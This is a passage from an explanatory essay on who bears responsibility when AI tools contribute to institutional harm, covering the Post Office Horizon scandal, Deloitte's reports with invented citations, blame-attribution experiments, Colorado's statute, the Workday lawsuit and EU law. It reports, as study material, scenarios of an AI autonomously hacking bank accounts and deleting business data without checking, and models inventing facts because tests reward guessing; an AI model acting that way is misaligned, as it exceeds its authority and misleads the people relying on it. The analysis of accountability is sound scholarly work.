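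People can start scapegoating after the harm is done, without having planned anything, whereas laundering a decision requires someone to have given a process a part in it and vouched for that process. A college that buys a scoring tool, tells applicants it is objective and answers every complaint by pointing to the score is laundering its decisions, even if the scores are right.

The humanities grants don't fit this pattern. The termination letters did not mention ChatGPT, so nobody was using its supposed neutrality to reassure the grantees. The government blamed ChatGPT only in court. If DOGE hid its responsibility when it sent the letters, it did so by putting the acting chairman's name on them.

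### When nobody can be made to answer

Dan Davies popularised the term *accountability sink* in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). It describes an arrangement in which the people you can reach have no power to change a decision, and the people who have that power never need to hear from you. For example, when an airline gives your seat to somebody else, the gate attendant can neither give it back nor tell you who could.

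An accountability sink can develop by accident as an organisation adds rules and call centres, even without computers. Nobody has to lie or attribute anything to a machine. A sink differs from a responsibility gap because there may be several people who deserve blame, but complaints do not reach them.

The Dutch childcare benefits affair fits the description well, because even a sympathetic official could not have told a parent why the software had selected their file. Accountability needs somebody who can question the decision-maker, judge the answer and perhaps impose a penalty. Cooper and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Mark Bovens, call this a "forum". For years the parents had no forum that could make the authority answer their questions.

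A chatbot on a complaints line can make an accountability sink harder to notice, because it will discuss a case politely for as long as the caller likes. The caller may take some time to realise that it can't change anything.

Some accountability sinks are useful. Examiners who mark anonymous scripts can be fair partly because no parent can plead with them, and a benefits officer who had to satisfy every angry caller would soon favour the loudest. Whether a sink is harmful depends on whether people have another way to get the decision reconsidered. The college's helpline would do little harm if the student could also appeal to a panel that could reopen the file.

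### The employee who takes the impact

People who can't reach the person in charge tend to shout at the attendant. An institution can make a similar but more lasting mistake when it investigates a failure and looks no further than the employee closest to it.

If that employee had little control over the system, they become a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes the name from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry. This can happen by accident or on purpose.

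In one of the clearest examples, the British Post Office blamed sub-postmasters for shortfalls reported by its Horizon accounting system. The sub-postmasters ran local branches and had to use Horizon, but they couldn't inspect how it worked or see changes that engineers made to their accounts remotely. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money and often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting, while insisting that the system was robust. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with Horizon. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in the software could have caused shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office had for years avoided the conclusion that its software was faulty by treating each shortfall as the act of one dishonest person.

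Other cases are less clear because the operator did have some control. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving and had stopped putting a second person in its test cars. The driver could have watched the road, so she deserved some of the blame. She was a crumple zone only to the extent that she also took the blame for Uber's decisions.

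So applying the term to an employee doesn't settle whether the employee is guilty. Someone must establish how much control the employee had before claiming that others have exaggerated it. In the college example, the clerk could have opened the application but could not have changed the workload. If the college dismisses the clerk and then gives the replacement two minutes per file, it has blamed the clerk for the workload as well as for not opening the application.

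### Whom do observers blame?

Psychologists have tested how people assign blame when an AI is involved, and their results seem to conflict. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told 50 people about a man who asked an AI to "generate money quickly". The AI decided by itself to hack bank accounts. On separate scales from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average of 78 for blame and the man 45. They also considered the AI more of a cause of the losses and better able to foresee them.

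Two further studies varied who chose what, and swapped the parts of the human and the AI:

| What happened | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The person told the AI to hack and it did | 87 | 47 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told the person to hack and the person did | 87 | 57 |
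| The AI asked for money and the person chose to hack | 94 | 26 |

Participants mostly blamed whoever had chosen the crime. When a human and an AI had both knowingly taken part, participants blamed the human more, whether the human had given the order or carried it out. They also judged the same choice more harshly when a human made it, rating a person who decided to hack at 94 and an AI that did so at 74.

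The figure of 49 is surprising because participants blamed the man about as much as when he had asked for money. In this version he had only told the AI about his political projects and his hope of funding a campaign, and the AI then started pursuing money and influence on its own initiative. Participants may have been reluctant to clear the only human in the story of all blame, or they may have chosen the middle of the scale because they were unsure.

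In a fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer, which had skipped security tests that might have revealed the danger. Participants rated the developer and the AI as causes to about the same degree. Compared with earlier participants, they rated the AI almost the same but judged the user more leniently, even though in this version he had also left the AI unsupervised.

In the last study the AI had two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Blame for the man who had asked for money fell from 50 to 28, though he had done nothing different. The drop may reflect differences between participants, because Carro and Lagnado compared people from separate studies, whose average ages were about 38 and 45. The comparisons with swapped roles and with the developer have the same weakness. But if the effect is real, an institution could reduce the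 blame on its staff by describing one chatbot as an "intake model", a "risk engine" and a "drafting assistant".

In the experiments on delegated cheating, people were more dishonest when they could give a machine a goal without telling it to lie. If observers then put most of the blame on the machine for choosing the method, a manager who wants fewer successful claims has a reason to give the software that goal without saying how to reach it.

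### When the AI is a teammate

Other experiments suggest that people place more blame on a human who works with an AI. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues ran four studies with 1,801 people in total (*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, 2026). Participants read about a two-member bank team that had mishandled loans, for instance by discriminating against applicants. One member was an employee and the other was either an AI or a second employee, and the story didn't indicate which of them had made the mistake. Participants divided 100 points of responsibility between the two members.

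The employee received more blame when the teammate was an AI. The gap ranged from 7 points to about 13. (A summary table puts the largest gap at 14, but the averages in the text give 13, which also fits that study's overall result.) The gap appeared for trivial filing errors as well as falsified records. It also appeared when participants imagined being the employee, although they blamed themselves less than they blamed a stranger.

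People did not always blame the human more than the AI. In the first study, participants who imagined working with an AI took 48 of the 100 points themselves and left 52 to the AI. Those who imagined working with a human colleague took 41.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to autonomy. Participants thought the employee had more freedom to decide than the AI did, and in the study that measured this, the perceived difference statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. How much of a mind participants saw in the AI did not account for the effect. The explanation is plausible but uncertain, because participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility and may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. The researchers also had not registered their predictions in advance.

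The sliders also had only two ends, so participants could not blame the bank that had paired an employee with an AI, or the company that made the AI. Carro and Lagnado's fourth study suggests that the employee's share of the blame would have fallen if participants had had those options. An internal inquiry limited to whether "the user or the system" failed has the same defect. These results suggest that it would tend to blame the user more than an inquiry into two colleagues would blame either of them.

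### What happens when the AI can't be blamed

A court has to divide fault among people and organisations, even if jurors blame the machine. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases each. In one case, an author's unpublished manuscript leaked after an editor used an AI system on it. The jurors divided 100 points of fault among the victim, the company that ran the AI, the user and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the points again.

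Of the 190 people who passed the comprehension check in both cases, 69 (36 per cent) assigned the AI some fault at least once. Their views on how far everyday AI systems can plan or feel pain hardly predicted whether they did so.

Three of the jurors happened to give identical answers about the manuscript at first, and then did different things with the AI's 15 points:

| | Victim | AI company | User | AI |
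|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Juror A afterwards | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Juror B afterwards | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Juror C afterwards | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Juror A gave all the AI's points to the company. Juror C moved blame to the victim and the user, including some of the company's. Juror B is harder to classify. If the company should answer for everything its AI does, Juror B wrongly gave the victim and the user 8 points between them. But if the AI is removed and the others keep their relative shares, their 10, 40 and 35 points become about 12, 47 and 41, which are the numbers Juror B wrote.

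Nguyen and colleagues give two very different estimates of how often the victim or user is left with too much of the AI's blame, depending on who should take it on. If the company should absorb all of it, this happened in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73 per cent). If everyone's share should grow in proportion, it happened in 26 of 95 (27 per cent). The second count omits two judgments that had given the AI all the fault, which left no other shares to scale up. The percentages measure how often excess blame shifted to victims and users, not how much of the AI's blame they received.

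The higher figure depends on a view about what companies owe. One argument for it is that employers are vicariously liable for their staff and shouldn't escape that liability by replacing staff with software. But about a quarter of the judgments that blamed the AI were about stories written so that the company had not contributed to the harm. A juror who gave the AI's points to the user in those stories may have been following the facts. Some jurors may also have changed their minds on a second reading, and no comparison group repeated the task with the AI still on the list. The lower figure is therefore better evidence that people shift blame onto the wrong party, and it still includes jurors like C.

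Shifting blame to the victim can cost the victim money. If the author had lost $100,000 and the law reduced damages by the victim's share of the fault, the author would recover $90,000 under Juror A's division of blame, $88,000 under Juror B's and $75,000 under Juror C's. In the few American states that bar claimants who are even slightly at fault, the author would recover nothing under any of the three.

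### Why the results differ

The experiments conflict less than it seems from their headlines, partly because they make different comparisons. Carro and Lagnado mostly compared an AI with its user. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an employee who has an AI teammate with one who has a human teammate. People could blame an AI more than its user and still blame that user more than they would if a human colleague had helped.

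The descriptions of the AI also differed. In Carro and Lagnado's first story, it "took the initiative" and acted "autonomously". The bank story described no such independence, and participants apparently assumed that the AI had little. Calling the pair a team may have strengthened that assumption, because people expect the human in a team like this to be in charge. The mock jurors, who had just learned a legal test of reasonable care, disagreed among themselves. One gave 65 points to an AI that had deleted business data "without checking with anyone first", while another gave an AI fewer points because its company should have taught it better.

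The user's intent made the largest difference. When he asked for the crime himself, his blame rose from 50 to 87 and the AI's fell from 74 to 47, although the AI still did the hacking.

An official who pastes a chatbot's invention into a memo usually means no harm and didn't choose the false words. Observers who hear that the chatbot "decided" something will probably be inclined to blame it. If they hear that the organisation had a "human in the loop", they may well blame the human. This is a guess, because no experiment here tested an institution's press statements. But an institution can easily choose either description of the same events, and the public won't learn from either one whether the official had time to open the file.

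### Is blaming the AI useful?

Someone could accept that a chatbot isn't morally responsible and still think people should blame it loudly, because the blame shows what needs fixing. Masley makes a similar case in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*. When someone has a breakdown while using ChatGPT, the public can condemn OpenAI, a single identifiable company that can change its program. The anonymous people who encourage each other's delusions online are much harder to find or change.

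Blaming the tool has some merit. If lecturers at ten universities complain that the same detector flags the same kind of honest essay, its maker can discover a fault that no single university would have noticed. Staff may also find it easier to report a tool's mistake than their own, which matters if working with an AI makes them feel more responsible for errors they didn't cause.

But the pressure works only because people at OpenAI respond to it, so in Masley's example the company is accountable rather than the computer. Masley also accepts that nobody should use computers to dodge accountability. Blame is informative only if it identifies what failed, and complaints about "AI" don't show whether the fault lay in the model, the question or the missing check. A better chatbot would still have had to guess what Fox meant by DEI, and still nobody would have opened the grant applications.

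In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot's words had been misleading, and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Moffatt still had to wait another year and go to a tribunal to get any money back.

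## What the makers and suppliers of the tool answer for

Moffatt made a claim only against Air Canada, so the tribunal didn't have to consider who had built the chatbot or whether they had built it badly. Under the strong conclusion, that the user alone is responsible, those questions would have been pointless. The student who lost the £800 grant would also have a complaint against the college but not against the chatbot's maker.

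Makers train tendencies into their models before anyone uses them, so the claim that an AI has no aims beyond its user's can't support the conclusion that makers aren't responsible for the harm. An older argument for the same conclusion is that tools are neutral and any harm comes from the people who use them.

### Are tools neutral?

In a 2014 essay whose title begins "Guns don't kill, people kill", the philosopher Joseph Pitt argues that technology is neutral because only people have values. If a critic claims that a bridge embodies its designer's prejudice, Pitt asks where in the bridge we would find it, since the plans show only stone and roadway. In his view, the prejudice belonged to the designer, and we should criticise the designer for it.

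That may well be right, but it doesn't support the strong conclusion, because designers are people too. If a fraud detector flags foreigners more often than citizens, Pitt's view traces responsibility to whoever chose its inputs as well as to the official who acted on its scores.

Pitt was partly answering Langdon Winner, who argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that a design can settle a political question. Winner's famous example is the bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. The planner Robert Moses supposedly had them built too low for buses, to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from the beach. Later writers doubt the story, partly because the parkways were closed to buses anyway. Even so, no driver can get a bus under a bridge that is too low, so a designer can decide something users cannot change.

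In another of Winner's examples, Cyrus McCormick installed new moulding machines in his Chicago factory in the 1880s. They made worse castings at a higher cost, but unskilled workers could run them, and McCormick wanted to break the skilled moulders' union. The example shows that a machine can have political effects, but not that its maker is responsible for them, because the political purpose was the buyer's.

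The sociologist Bruno Latour rejected both "guns kill" and "people kill" because he thought each slogan treats the person and the gun as fixed before they meet. A man who only wants to frighten somebody may find, with a gun in his hand, that he wants to kill. On Latour's account, the killer is the combination of the man and the gun, which has a goal that neither had before.

Something similar could happen at the college. Suppose its managers buy a chatbot so that clerks can read applications more thoroughly. They notice that a clerk with a chatbot can finish a memo in two minutes, and they make that the target. The college now refuses grants on unread applications, though nobody bought the chatbot for that purpose.

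A maker who can predict how a tool will change its buyers' habits bears some responsibility when it does. Latour concluded that people and things share responsibility for what they do together. This is sensible if it means that both are causes. If it means that both deserve blame, it assigns blame to things that can't answer for it, which helps people who want to reduce their own share.

### Harm from ordinary use

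In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey go much further than Winner or Latour. They argue that AI systems work in ways that "degrade and are likely to destroy" institutions such as universities, courts and a free press. Their argument is about *affordances*, meaning what a design makes easy or hard to do. They say AI systems erode expertise, short-circuit decision-making and isolate people from one another, and they call current systems "a death sentence for civic institutions".

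The tool can do harm without anyone misusing it. *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026) summarises the argument that, in most instances, AI does the damage while "working exactly as intended". In a Lawfare interview, Hartzog and Silbey discussed their view that accurate answers undermine expertise, as inaccurate ones do (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026). If a chatbot gives the clerk a correct summary every day for a year, the clerk may stop learning how to read an application, and the college would then lose the person who could have caught a mistake in the second year. It would also lose the conversation in which the clerk would have asked a colleague what counts as hardship.

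Some evidence supports this mechanism, such as the study in which doctors became worse at finding tumours unaided after months of working with AI. But a loss of skill need not destroy an institution. A hospital could have its doctors read some scans without AI, and a college could have its staff read some applications without it.

Perlman (2026), in *A Response to "How AI Destroys Institutions"*, calls the paper's argument provocative but objects to its method. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, admires the paper but wants "Generative" added to its title, because the criticism applies to current approaches and not to every possible kind of AI.

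Another difficulty with the argument is that the institutions in question were often neither transparent nor accountable before they had AI, as in the early years of the Dutch childcare affair. Showing that the design of AI destroys institutions would therefore require comparing similar offices with and without AI over several years, including offices that use it carefully.

Even a weaker version of the claim would count against the strong conclusion. If ordinary use wears down the ability to check, a maker can't answer every complaint by saying that the customer should have checked. The managers who bought the tool would still be responsible for letting their staff lose the skill, because they can see it happening in their own office and the maker can't.

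### What the maker controls and what the user controls

By the everyday argument, people are responsible for harm that they had a duty to prevent and could have prevented. By the same argument, the tool's makers are also responsible where preventing the harm depends on things that only they can know or change.

A maker can measure a tool's error rate by testing it on thousands of cases with known answers, but a clerk sees one case at a time. If the tool is wrong about one application in twenty, a clerk who checks twenty has a 36 per cent chance of finding no errors, and a clerk who finds none may reasonably conclude that the tool is reliable. A maker that knows the error rate and doesn't disclose it leaves the clerk with a false impression that it could easily have corrected.

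The maker also largely controls how confident a model's wording is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argues that models invent facts partly because the usual tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with even a 10 per cent chance of being right gains on average by guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, a model that is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is more than zero only if *p* is above 75 per cent. Below that, it scores better on average if it says "I don't know". A clerk can ask a chatbot to say when it is unsure, but can't change what its training rewarded.

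Warnings are harder to judge. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue that the line under ChatGPT's text box, which warns of mistakes and tells users to check important information, "subtly shifts the verification burden onto users", while the product's confident tone encourages people to believe its answers. They cite a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45 per cent of the time. They also accept that some users, such as lawyers, have professional duties to check.

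A supplier's warning that its model can be wrong is a reason to blame a clerk who ignores it. But the warning would be the same whether the model was wrong once in ten answers or once in ten thousand, so it doesn't help anybody decide how much checking to do. Turnitin's advice not to rely on its report alone was far more useful, because it told universities what not to do.

Marketing can undo a warning. If a salesperson tells the college that its staff will no longer need to read applications, a warning in small grey type does not shift responsibility back to the clerk. The managers who believed the salesperson have a partial excuse, though they could have asked how the claim had been tested.

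**Foreseeable misuse** is misuse that a maker can predict without knowing anything about the particular customer. The company behind the chatbot has never heard of this college, but it knows from public research that offices are short of time and that people often accept fluent answers. It could make the model flag, for example, any statement about an applicant that doesn't appear in the text the clerk pasted in.

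The user decides what to use the answer for, how much will depend on it, and whether to act on it. ChatGPT's maker could not know that Fox would use a "yes" to end somebody's funding. A chatbot's maker can't tell whether an answer is for a pub quiz or a court report unless the user's request makes that clear.

In the college case, the maker answers for a product that confidently states invented facts, at least if it could have reduced this at a reasonable cost. The college answers for refusing a grant because of an invented fact. A better product or a glance at the application would have prevented the student's £800 loss, so neither the maker nor the college can excuse itself by blaming the other.

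### Horizon: a supplier and a prosecutor

The Post Office scandal is the best-documented case of a supplier and an institution causing harm together, though it involved ordinary accounting software rather than AI. The Japanese company Fujitsu supplied the software, Horizon, which the Post Office introduced to its branches from 1999.

The Post Office, not Fujitsu, prosecuted people, but Fujitsu controlled important technical evidence on which the prosecutions and demands for money depended, as BTW Media's *Fujitsu Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal* points out. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had given expert evidence in its cases without disclosing bugs he knew about. The engineer later told the public inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him. If both are right, the engineer withheld information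 the court needed, and the Post Office failed to tell him that he had to disclose it. In January 2024 Paul Patterson, Fujitsu's European head, told MPs that the company had known of bugs, had helped with the prosecutions, and had a moral obligation to contribute to compensation.

The inquiry's chairman, Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025, concentrating on what happened to the victims and on compensation. In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, he traced the harm to "misplaced reliance upon the dependability and accuracy of Horizon". Thousands of people lost money, many lost homes or businesses, and some went to prison. He found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, and concluded that Post Office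 bosses should have known the system was faulty.

TechMarketView's *Post Office and Fujitsu knew about Horizon's "bugs, errors and defects"* (2025) quotes Sir Wyn Williams as blaming "wholly unacceptable behaviour" by individuals connected with both the Post Office and Fujitsu. How he will divide the responsibility is still unknown. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026), dated 8 July, he wrote that the other five volumes were some months from completion and would appear together. He had sent warning letters to the people and organisations he criticises in two of those volumes, and they can respond before he decides on the final wording. The police are running a separate criminal investigation, which was concentrating on 15 suspects by the end of November 2026, according to headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

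Compensation is being paid before the inquiry has finished reporting. The schemes had paid about £1.628 billion by June 2026, according to BTW Media. The government wants Fujitsu to contribute substantially, but this depends on the inquiry's next report, according to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of the government's July reply to MPs. Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026) reported that the MPs had urged Fujitsu to make an interim payment immediately. One former sub-postmaster, Lee Castleton, is suing both Fujitsu and the Post Office, according to Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026*.

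Fujitsu and the Post Office were both responsible for the Horizon convictions. Holding only the user of a tool responsible would clear Fujitsu entirely, and blaming only Fujitsu would be just as bad a mistake. Bugs in accounting software are common, and if the Post Office had investigated each shortfall with an open mind, most of Horizon's bugs would have taken somebody a few hours to deal with. Errors led to convictions because Fujitsu didn't disclose what it knew and the Post Office didn't want to find out.

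### Deloitte and its clients

In July 2025 the Australian government published an independent review of the system that automates penalties for unemployed people who miss their obligations. It had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about US$290,000 for the review. A researcher noticed that the review cited academic papers that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment in a case about Robodebt, another automated welfare scheme, over which the government had lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

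Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosing that it had used a language model supplied through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and had to refund part of the fee. A month later, reporters found similar errors in a 526-page report on health staffing, for which the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). Gail Tomblin Murphy, a researcher cited in the report, said that the paper attributed to her didn't exist and that she had worked with only three of its six other supposed authors. Deloitte Canada replied that it had used AI only "to support a small number of research citations".

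These errors passed from a model to a consultant to a government department before reaching the public. Deloitte was both the chatbot's user and the department's supplier. It had a much stronger duty to check than the model's maker did, because its clients were paying for expert judgement and for references that somebody had read. A maker can warn that its model invents citations, but it can't check the ones in a consultant's finished report. Deloitte's staff could have looked up each paper in a minute or two.

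The departments have a better excuse than the college's bursar because they had paid a reputable firm and had no obvious reason to think its references were invented. But they were going to use the reports to make decisions about other people, and an official could have looked up ten references in half an hour.

Deloitte said in both cases that the corrections didn't affect its findings. This is easier to believe when a false citation is incidental than in the case of the Canadian report, which, according to the original investigation, used invented papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness. If those conclusions are unchanged, Deloitte should be able to show what other evidence supports them.

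### Dividing fault in Colorado

Legislators have begun to set out in law how fault is divided. Colorado's governor signed a statute on 14 May 2026 to replace an earlier AI act. The new statute takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as the statute is titled, covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care or essential public services.

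Using an automated tool is no defence if such a decision breaks Colorado's discrimination laws, and a court must then decide how much of the fault lies with developers and how much with deployers. The court can divide fault only between these two groups, whereas the mock jurors also gave points to the AI. The statute creates no new way to assign a share to the victim.

Suppose a court awards a rejected borrower $100,000 and assigns 70 per cent of the fault to the lender and 30 per cent to the software's developer. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the borrower gets only $70,000 unless other Colorado law makes the lender liable for the full amount. Under Quiggin's rule for cases where nobody can tell who made the mistake, the lender would cover the remaining $30,000.

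The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. The developer must tell deployers about the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses and known limitations, and explain how to monitor it. These disclosures cover much of what only the developer can know, although the statute doesn't expressly require the developer to disclose an error rate.

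The statute exempts a chatbot that answers people's questions if nobody markets, configures or intends it for important decisions and its acceptable-use policy forbids them. A college that used one to refuse grants would presumably lose the exemption, because it intended that use, but the maker could reply that it had never intended it. The statute's documentation duties also apply to a developer that learns its tool is being used for important decisions, but only if those uses are consistent with the intended and contracted ones. So a chatbot company could apparently know that thousands of offices were ignoring its policy and still owe them nothing under this law.

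This rule gives makers a reason to forbid a use on paper and do little to stop it. The argument for the rule is that makers would otherwise be liable for every strange thing a customer did. Making them liable for uses they could reasonably foresee and cheaply prevent would have addressed both problems better.

### When a vendor acts for the employer

American courts are considering another way to hold suppliers liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers. Federal discrimination law covers "any agent" of an employer (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*), and Mobley argues that employers made Workday their agent by letting it screen applicants.

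In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let him pursue claims that the software put some groups at a disadvantage. She reasoned that, on his account, the software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than applying employers' criteria "in a rote way". She contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over forty. Only the employer would be liable in that case, because the spreadsheet's maker made no decision about the applicants.

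One objection to this theory is that an agent normally works under the control of whoever appointed it, but an employer can't inspect Workday's software, let alone direct it. Chang answers that a right to control is enough, even if nobody uses it. An employer can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. Lawyers are also agents, even though the employers who appoint them can't direct their professional judgement.

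Software that only makes recommendations is a harder case. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost always follow the recommendation, but not if they treat it as one consideration among several. The vendor's liability would then depend partly on whether its customers check the recommendations. This seems unfair to a vendor whose customers ignore its instructions, but much less unfair to one that advertises how much reading its product saves. Chang suggests using such advertising as evidence. Under this test, careless recruiters would also make the vendor liable without reducing their employer's own liability.

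Chang contrasts this with *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement. A journalist had typed the prompt and realised within about ninety minutes that the answer was false. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because of its warnings. In Chang's view, the journalist still decided what to believe, whereas an employer that lets software reject applicants has handed that decision to the software.

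Mobley hasn't shown that the software discriminates, and Chang's reading of agency law rests mainly on early rulings by one trial judge. In May 2025 Lin let other applicants aged forty and over join the age claim. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss most of the amended lawsuit (Fellows, 2026). Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that the lawsuit would include claims under Californian law. In November Workday asked her to break up the group of about 15,000 people, which would leave each of them to sue separately. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027. Few people could afford to sue over a job application on their own, so her decision on the group may matter as much as the argument about agents.

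### What European product law leaves out

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

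In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it, including misuse that the maker could have foreseen. The maker's liability to the victim doesn't shrink because somebody else, such as a careless institution, also contributed to the damage. Nor can the maker exclude it by contract. All this is much tougher on makers than Colorado's rule, but the directive covers only certain kinds of damage:

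| Harm to a person | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death, injury or a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| Loss of personal data, such as family photographs | Yes, unless the person used the data for work |
| A refused grant or a false debt | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Rejection for a job because of age or race | No, because discrimination alone doesn't count |
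| Exposure of private information | No, because a breach of privacy alone doesn't count |

Most of the institutional harms described so far are in the bottom three rows. If a scheme like Robodebt used defective software bought from a supplier, the directive might help the family of someone who died, but not the hundreds of thousands of people who paid debts they didn't owe. Even the family would have to show that a debt calculator was defective in the sense of being unsafe, and it is hard to predict how a court would rule on that.

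The directive grew out of rules for faulty household goods such as kettles, which helps explain its list of harms. People can still use other laws on discrimination, privacy and negligence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims, including discrimination claims, easier to prove, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

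### Terms and conditions

Where the law leaves room, contracts decide who pays. A supplier can promise to *indemnify* a customer (cover its losses if somebody sues) or require the customer to indemnify the supplier. Chang notes that Workday already negotiates such terms with its more than ten thousand customers, and regards this as the normal way for businesses to share risk. It works tolerably well between two large companies with lawyers. But if a supplier can pass the whole cost of its own discrimination to its customers, it has less reason to prevent it. Colorado's statute therefore voids such promises when they cover a party's own discriminatory acts. A developer that has supplied the required documents still keeps its protection against uses it never intended.

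Most people who use a chatbot at work accept the supplier's standard terms without negotiating. In the consumer terms that took effect in December 2024, OpenAI told users to check the output and forbade them to use output about a person for decisions with a legal or material effect on that person, including those about education, employment and credit. It also limited its liability to $100 or the previous year's fees, whichever was greater. A clerk who used a personal account to assess the grant application would have broken those terms, probably without having read them.

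The student never agreed to the terms, so the terms can't take away the student's rights against the maker. But those rights may be of little use in England, because English courts seldom allow a negligence claim against a stranger for a purely financial loss. A claim against the college is the better option in practice, even if the maker is partly to blame.

A ban of this kind does shift some responsibility to a buyer who knows about it. If a college's managers have read the clause and still use the chatbot to refuse grants, they are in much the same position as Sparrow's forewarned army. The ban shifts much less responsibility if the maker's sales staff are showing the college how quickly the chatbot can process applications.

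## What counts as real human review

Suppliers tell customers to check an AI tool's output, and customers who get into trouble usually say that a member of staff checked it. The college could truthfully tell the student who lost the £800 grant that the bursar signed the refusal. But the bursar had about six minutes for each memo and didn't know that a chatbot had written part of this one, so the signature is very weak evidence that anybody checked it.

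*Meaningful human review* is review by someone with the time, information, competence and authority to reject the output. The bursar would need about fifteen minutes to compare a memo with the application, and would need to have the application and know which sentences came from a chatbot. A competent reviewer knows enough about the subject and the tool to recognise a mistake, but many of the online workers who checked emissions figures did not. A reviewer with authority must be able to make a rejection take effect, and the acting chairman of the humanities agency objected without effect.

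A review fails if any one of these four conditions is missing. For example, an expert with a whole day to spare can't find an invented fact without the file. The organisation has to provide all four, but a reviewer who has them can still sign without reading, so whether a review took place also depends on what the reviewer did.

Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* cites reports that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna rejected claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors presumably had the medical knowledge and the power to approve a claim, but nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds.

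When asked about human oversight, teams tend to point to an organisational chart, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A chart shows who was supposed to check an output, but it doesn't prove that they did. Helming and Marsh's guidelines for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, suggest a better test, which is to ask the approver what alternatives they considered and where they recorded what they accepted or rejected. An approver who can't answer probably approved the output without properly reviewing it.

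### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies if three conditions are met:

1. There is a decision about the person.
2. The decision is based solely on automated processing.
3. It has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

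An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

An institution could try to get around the word "solely" by having somebody click "approve". European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidance they finalised in 2018, which says that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. These requirements cover three of the four conditions and more or less imply the fourth, time, because nobody can consider all the data without it.

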